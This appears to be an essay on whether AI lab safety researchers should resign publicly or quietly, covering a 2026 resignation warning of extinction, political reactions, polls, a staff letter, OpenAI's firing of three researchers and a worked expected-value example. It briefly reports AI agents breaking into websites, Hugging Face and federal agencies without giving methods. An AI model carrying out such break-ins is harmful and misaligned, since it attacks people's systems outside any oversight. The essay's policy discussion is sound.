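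Hubinger and Marks presumably stood to gain from the listing, and some people read Hubinger's post as deliberate fear marketing. Others thought it a dreadful gaffe, which seems closer to what happened. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, demanded a delay to Anthropic's listing until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) also report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that they had been talking to dozens of people inside the labs for months and found them "increasingly spooked". People running a marketing campaign would not usually keep it up in private conversations for that long.

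### Why 150 million views?

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Leike's thread of May 2024 had about 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which had roughly 1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, even if the same person has already seen it, so the number of people who read Coxon's post was far below 150 million.

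Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was good because the public had already turned against the industry over data centres. In one recent survey, 64% said building them quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In other surveys, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. When Leike resigned, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres. Public anger may have helped Coxon, but Sharma posted while opinion was turning, and few people noticed him. People angry about their electricity bills also have no particular reason to share a post about extinction.

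Lichtenberg also calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which seems wrong. Leike wrote about one company's culture and computing power. Sharma wrote two pages with footnotes, dwelt on "interconnected crises" beyond AI, and ended with a plan to study poetry. Coxon wrote that everyone might soon die and that the people responsible knew it. Strangers could grasp that in seconds, and the summer's break-ins had given them a reason to take it seriously. Then the head of alignment science at the company Coxon had just left agreed with him. These three differences probably explain more than data centres do, though three resignations are too few to separate the causes with confidence.

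Another explanation for the post's spread is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem likelier because people keep hearing it, and each person who repeats it makes it more familiar to others. A cascade can start by chance, depending on when an early post appears or which accounts share it. True and false claims can spread this way equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

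His colleagues' agreement added information that further reposts did not, because Hubinger and Marks had formed their opinions over years of work on the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz called their response a preference cascade, in which people who already privately hold a view admit to it once others do.

### What changed by December

Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. A week later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described several bipartisan efforts that had begun or been revived since the insiders went public.

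Most of these politicians had started work on AI before Coxon resigned, and when they gave reasons they tended to cite the break-ins. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems, citing "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites" in their letter. Sanders had already asked three chief executives to stop building. On 16 September he held a private briefing for senators, where the three invited speakers included Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September Hawley led a hearing about making companies liable for what their agents do, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Coxon probably made all this more urgent and more visible, but without him the same senators would very likely have promoted much the same bills, perhaps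 some weeks later and to smaller audiences.

Daniel Kokotajlo testified at Hawley's hearing two and a half years after he resigned from OpenAI. He told the senators that he had left partly "so I could speak more freely about the industry" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Measuring only the first few months after a public resignation may therefore underestimate its effect.

Opponents of regulation changed their positions little at first. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and on 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Yet by mid-October six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, and in November the midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Coxon may have contributed to both developments.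 Other possible contributors are the news in late September that AI agents had broken into several federal agencies, and the AI companies' own leaders, who were by then asking for restraint.

Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Sam Altman later backed the plan. Coxon may have led Amodei to publish the essay sooner, but Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Amodei also rejected the remedy Coxon had suggested, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November.

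Coxon's influence is clearest in New York, where the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to testify as members considered ten AI bills. He appeared voluntarily on 5 October and said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control". Menin's bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports. Other bills would require outside validation of some systems before companies deploy them in the city, or let people sue developers for harm, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send witnesses only after Menin's office warned them of possible subpoenas.

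Even at the New York City Council hearing, Coxon was a less useful witness than Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind. Turner testified that he had sent its head, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. A council member can ask Google about that and expect an answer. The hearing also followed what *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) called a string of break-ins by AI agents, so Menin might have held it without Coxon. A city can set conditions on the AI systems that companies deploy there, but it has little power over how a lab in California trains its next model.

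Polls offer weak evidence that Coxon changed many minds. In October 2025, 53% of American adults already told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, a result quoted in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eight days after Coxon resigned, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure ten points higher, but pollsters word this question differently, which could explain the gap. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards.

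Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. One post cannot explain a three-year rise, and conservatives had heard the same warnings from the same insiders without becoming more worried.

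OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit terms in 2024 is still the clearest case in which outside pressure over departures changed what a lab does. The critics had a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience, but they objected to one contract clause that OpenAI could remove.

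## The argument that public exits cost influence

The main argument against resigning publicly is that it gives up influence. A safety researcher inside a lab can run experiments on unreleased models and object to a launch while there is still time to change it. Someone who resigns loses both abilities, even if they leave on good terms.

People who make this argument often combine two kinds of loss. Anyone who leaves a lab loses the access, computing power and say in decisions that came with the job, whether or not they speak publicly. If they do speak, former colleagues may also stop sharing what they know, other labs may hesitate to hire a critic, and managers may trust the remaining safety staff less for fear that one of them will speak out next. The losses that come with any exit are a reason to stay, but only the effects of speaking are a reason to prefer a quiet exit to a public one.

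### The case for staying

One argument for staying is based on a hypothetical company that is rushing and cares little about safety, but employs about ten people who do. In an online discussion of this scenario in early 2025, someone asked whether it meant fewer safety staff should quit in protest. A researcher who had talked to many people who left AI companies answered that few of them had quit in protest. Most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not directly criticised the company since. The researcher usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but made an exception for Anthropic, reasoning that plenty of others there would put reasonable safety measures in place anyway.

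Others thought this overrated what ten people can do. Almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder, so a small group without a powerful ally has to win an argument for each one. Guesses of the share of the company's computing power such a group could get ranged from 0.3% to 3%. The lower guesses look more realistic, because the much larger Superalignment team reportedly got only 1% to 2% despite OpenAI's public pledge.

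People who resign are also not typical insiders. A researcher whose requests for chips have been refused for months has reason to think their influence is small, so they probably give up less by leaving than their job title suggests. They could be underestimating their influence, because exhausted people are poor judges of slow progress, but they know more about it than the outsiders who tell them to stay.

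The participants disagreed about how many people had left in protest. One counted one or two, while another counted about six who had called OpenAI reckless as they left. Both could be right, since a person can leave for better work and still criticise the company. Someone who has already decided to leave for other reasons is giving up their job at the company either way, so they only have to decide whether to speak out.

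### What speaking costs an insider

A second discussion in 2025 was about whether safety researchers at the labs should publicly call for the race to superintelligence to stop. A Google DeepMind researcher argued that such a statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues whose goodwill the researcher needed. Large companies let staff talk to journalists and podcasters only as long as the staff don't cause alarming headlines. The researcher preferred to circulate memos internally, and doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when famous scientists had already said the same thing.

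A critic replied that politicians look to the labs for signs of danger and take calm to mean the scientists have things under control. The critic thought that if even a dozen respected people at one lab spoke openly, their colleagues would find it easier to do the same. And if a company would silence a researcher for a passing remark that the race is reckless, that researcher probably has little influence there to protect.

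The critic's position looks stronger after September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and then their chief executive all publicly backed much of Coxon's warning without leaving Anthropic. This is evidence only about Anthropic, though, and Google may be less tolerant of staff who make such statements.

Much of the DeepMind researcher's argument doesn't apply to people who have already resigned, because they no longer have media permission or internal standing to lose. Their former colleagues could still lose influence, but there is little evidence about how much, or even about whether they would lose influence rather than gain it. A manager who expects safety researchers to end up in the *Wall Street Journal* might share less information with them. But the same manager might also approve a request for computing power to avoid more bad publicity.

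### Christiano came back, Kokotajlo stayed outside

Paul Christiano's career seems to support leaving quietly. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A few months after he left, he explained in *AMA* that he wanted to do more theoretical work, and that staying was less useful because so many of the people he talked to had gone. He still thought OpenAI was a good place to do applied alignment research. His exit was quiet in that he gave reasons for leaving but no criticism.

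Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 with some formal power. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, though he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. The committee can halt a model's release, according to an agreement with California's attorney general that a reader quoted in the comments on Christiano's (2026) *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Other readers doubted that the committee would ever do so against the company's wishes.

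Christiano had spoken openly about AI risk in the meantime. In the 2021 discussion he described how AI might drive humanity extinct, and he repeated the warning as he joined the board. He put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. This would have counted as a loud exit if he had published it while resigning. But he said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices specifically. His return suggests that a lab can take back someone who has warned about the whole industry, but it doesn't show what would have happened if he had accused OpenAI's leaders of recklessness in 2021.

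Christiano's quiet exit also lost him some trust outside the lab, though this took five years to appear. Readers commenting on his statement asked whether he had signed OpenAI's nondisparagement terms when he left, and he confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never said so publicly. One reader took this as a bad sign for his willingness to blow the whistle as a director, although another found his explanation reasonable. Another critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, interpreted the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies and resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, partly over Christiano's influence there.

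Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, refused OpenAI's exit papers. He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, which reached a large audience, and later *AI 2040*, which compares plans for avoiding disaster. He has no formal power over any lab, but Congress has asked him to testify, and when lab staff published a joint letter in July 2026, commentators shared his revised odds for the future along with other reactions. He would probably have had less influence as one of many researchers on OpenAI's governance team.

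### Why the famous cases mislead

Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of criticising OpenAI, Brundage founded an institute after a milder warning, and Kokotajlo has also been successful. These cases are weak evidence that speaking out does little harm to a career, since we know these names because things went well for them or because they were already prominent. A junior researcher who criticises a lab and then can't find work will rarely announce it, and the companies that turned them down won't disclose it.

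If 20 little-known researchers resigned publicly and 15 of them damaged their careers, speaking out would still look safe to outsiders who heard only about the other five. People who leave quietly are even harder to track. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 attempt to list them, found more than 500 former staff who might have signed the company's exit terms, and only five who had publicly reported being released from them. Most of those former staff have never been mentioned in this debate.

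People also choose whether to speak out when they leave. Doing so is less risky for those with savings, a strong reputation or another job waiting, so the people who speak out would probably have done well anyway. To measure how much influence people usually lose by speaking out, researchers would have to follow everyone who left a lab in a given year and compare public and quiet leavers of similar seniority.

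### The July 2026 letter

Staff can also speak without resigning, as many did in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked for the ability to slow AI development later, not for a slowdown now.

Reports give different numbers of signatories mainly because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), had 1,134 on the first day. Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. According to first-day figures that Mowshowitz quotes, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind.

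Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter himself and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so most of these people were not defying their employers by signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may simply value privacy, but with a share that large, it seems likely that some feared repercussions.

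The signers won management's support by using milder language. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that they were "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz also would have gone further, but thought they had said about as much as they could without losing important signers. The letter still reached politicians, and within a week Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Insiders can evidently speak together when their employers agree with them, but a resignation is more useful when the employer disagrees.

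### Refusing to do harmful work

On the day Coxon resigned, a proposal circulated online that employees who disagree with their employers should stay, refuse work they consider harmful, and let the company fire them. The rationale was that dismissing a respected colleague over a moral objection would embarrass executives and upset the rest of the team, so the company might negotiate instead. Another option in the proposal was that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse to work at all until training runs stop.

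Critics answered that a sensible company would not create a martyr. It could give the employee a harmless project, leave them out of decisions, and wait for a mistake that justified dismissal. Refusing all work would make that easier, because any employer can fire someone for not working. Safety staff also have less to refuse, since labs usually ask them to do safety research.

Outsiders would find a refusal harder to interpret than a resignation. Few people can see what an employee is declining to do, whereas a departure is visible to everyone, and the employee who refuses keeps collecting a large salary and vesting equity. Refusal is therefore a weaker signal than its supporters think, at least until the company acts.

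Refusal can work on a smaller scale. One OpenAI researcher was committed from their first day to avoiding harmful work, including making models more capable, and kept the job. The researcher credited a relaxed manager, an established reputation and a different company culture at the time. For someone in that position, refusing one project seems well worth trying before resigning, but the company would control the timing and public explanation of any dismissal.

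### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shows how much that control matters. The news broke on 1 October 2026, and a week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. There is no sign that they had planned a public protest before they were fired.

OpenAI said an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it published no details.

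The researchers gave three different accounts. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said the company told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other labs on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which he wrote with Korbak and Wang, says that he coordinated this with board members and executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

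Wang's case was mainly about her access to an executive's email, not about speaking to outsiders. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, so they could have broken a policy while doing what they believed was their job. But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, while Korbak says he was told that METR was the reason. Without documents, outsiders do not have enough evidence to conclude that OpenAI fires people for criticising it, or to accept an unspecified breach of trust as a full explanation.

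The dismissals may silence other staff even if OpenAI's account is correct. Staff who can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Working with evaluators is one of the main alternatives to resigning in public, and the dismissals may have made it risky. Someone who resigns can also explain their reasons before the company does, whereas these three first had to answer an accusation of misconduct.

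They addressed their letter partly to the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had joined only weeks earlier. If he argued for them in private, outsiders would have no way of knowing. Quiet influence is generally hard to judge because outsiders may not see its successes or its failures.

### A hypothetical choice

A hypothetical alignment researcher thinks her lab is moving too fast. She scores the good she could do over the next two years in arbitrary units. All the numbers in this example are invented.

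She expects to achieve 10 units by staying, and 8 by doing research at a nonprofit. She thinks that if she speaks, there is a 10% chance that somebody with power will act on what she says. That would be worth 50 units, so her statement has an expected value of 5. She also expects speaking to subtract 4 units, because she would lose access and weaken her former colleagues' position.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected good |
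|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 |
| Leave quietly | 8 | 8 |
| Leave loudly | 8 + 5 − 4 | 9 |

On these numbers, she should stay. If she then realises that management ignores most of her advice and lowers her estimate of the value of staying to 5, she should leave publicly. Her influence inside the lab determines whether she should leave, but not whether she should speak out when she does, because she loses that influence either way.

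Whether she does better to leave loudly or quietly depends on her chance of being heard and on how much she loses by speaking. Being heard is worth 50 units and speaking loses her 4, so a loud exit is better only if her chance of being heard is above 8%. At 5%, she would do better to leave quietly. If she lost only 1 unit by speaking, a 5% chance would be more than enough to justify a loud exit.

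A departing employee can raise the chance that her warning reaches a wide audience by having something specific to report and by talking to a journalist before she posts. She still can't predict how many people will see it. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon both gave warnings as they left the same company, and their audiences were very different in size.
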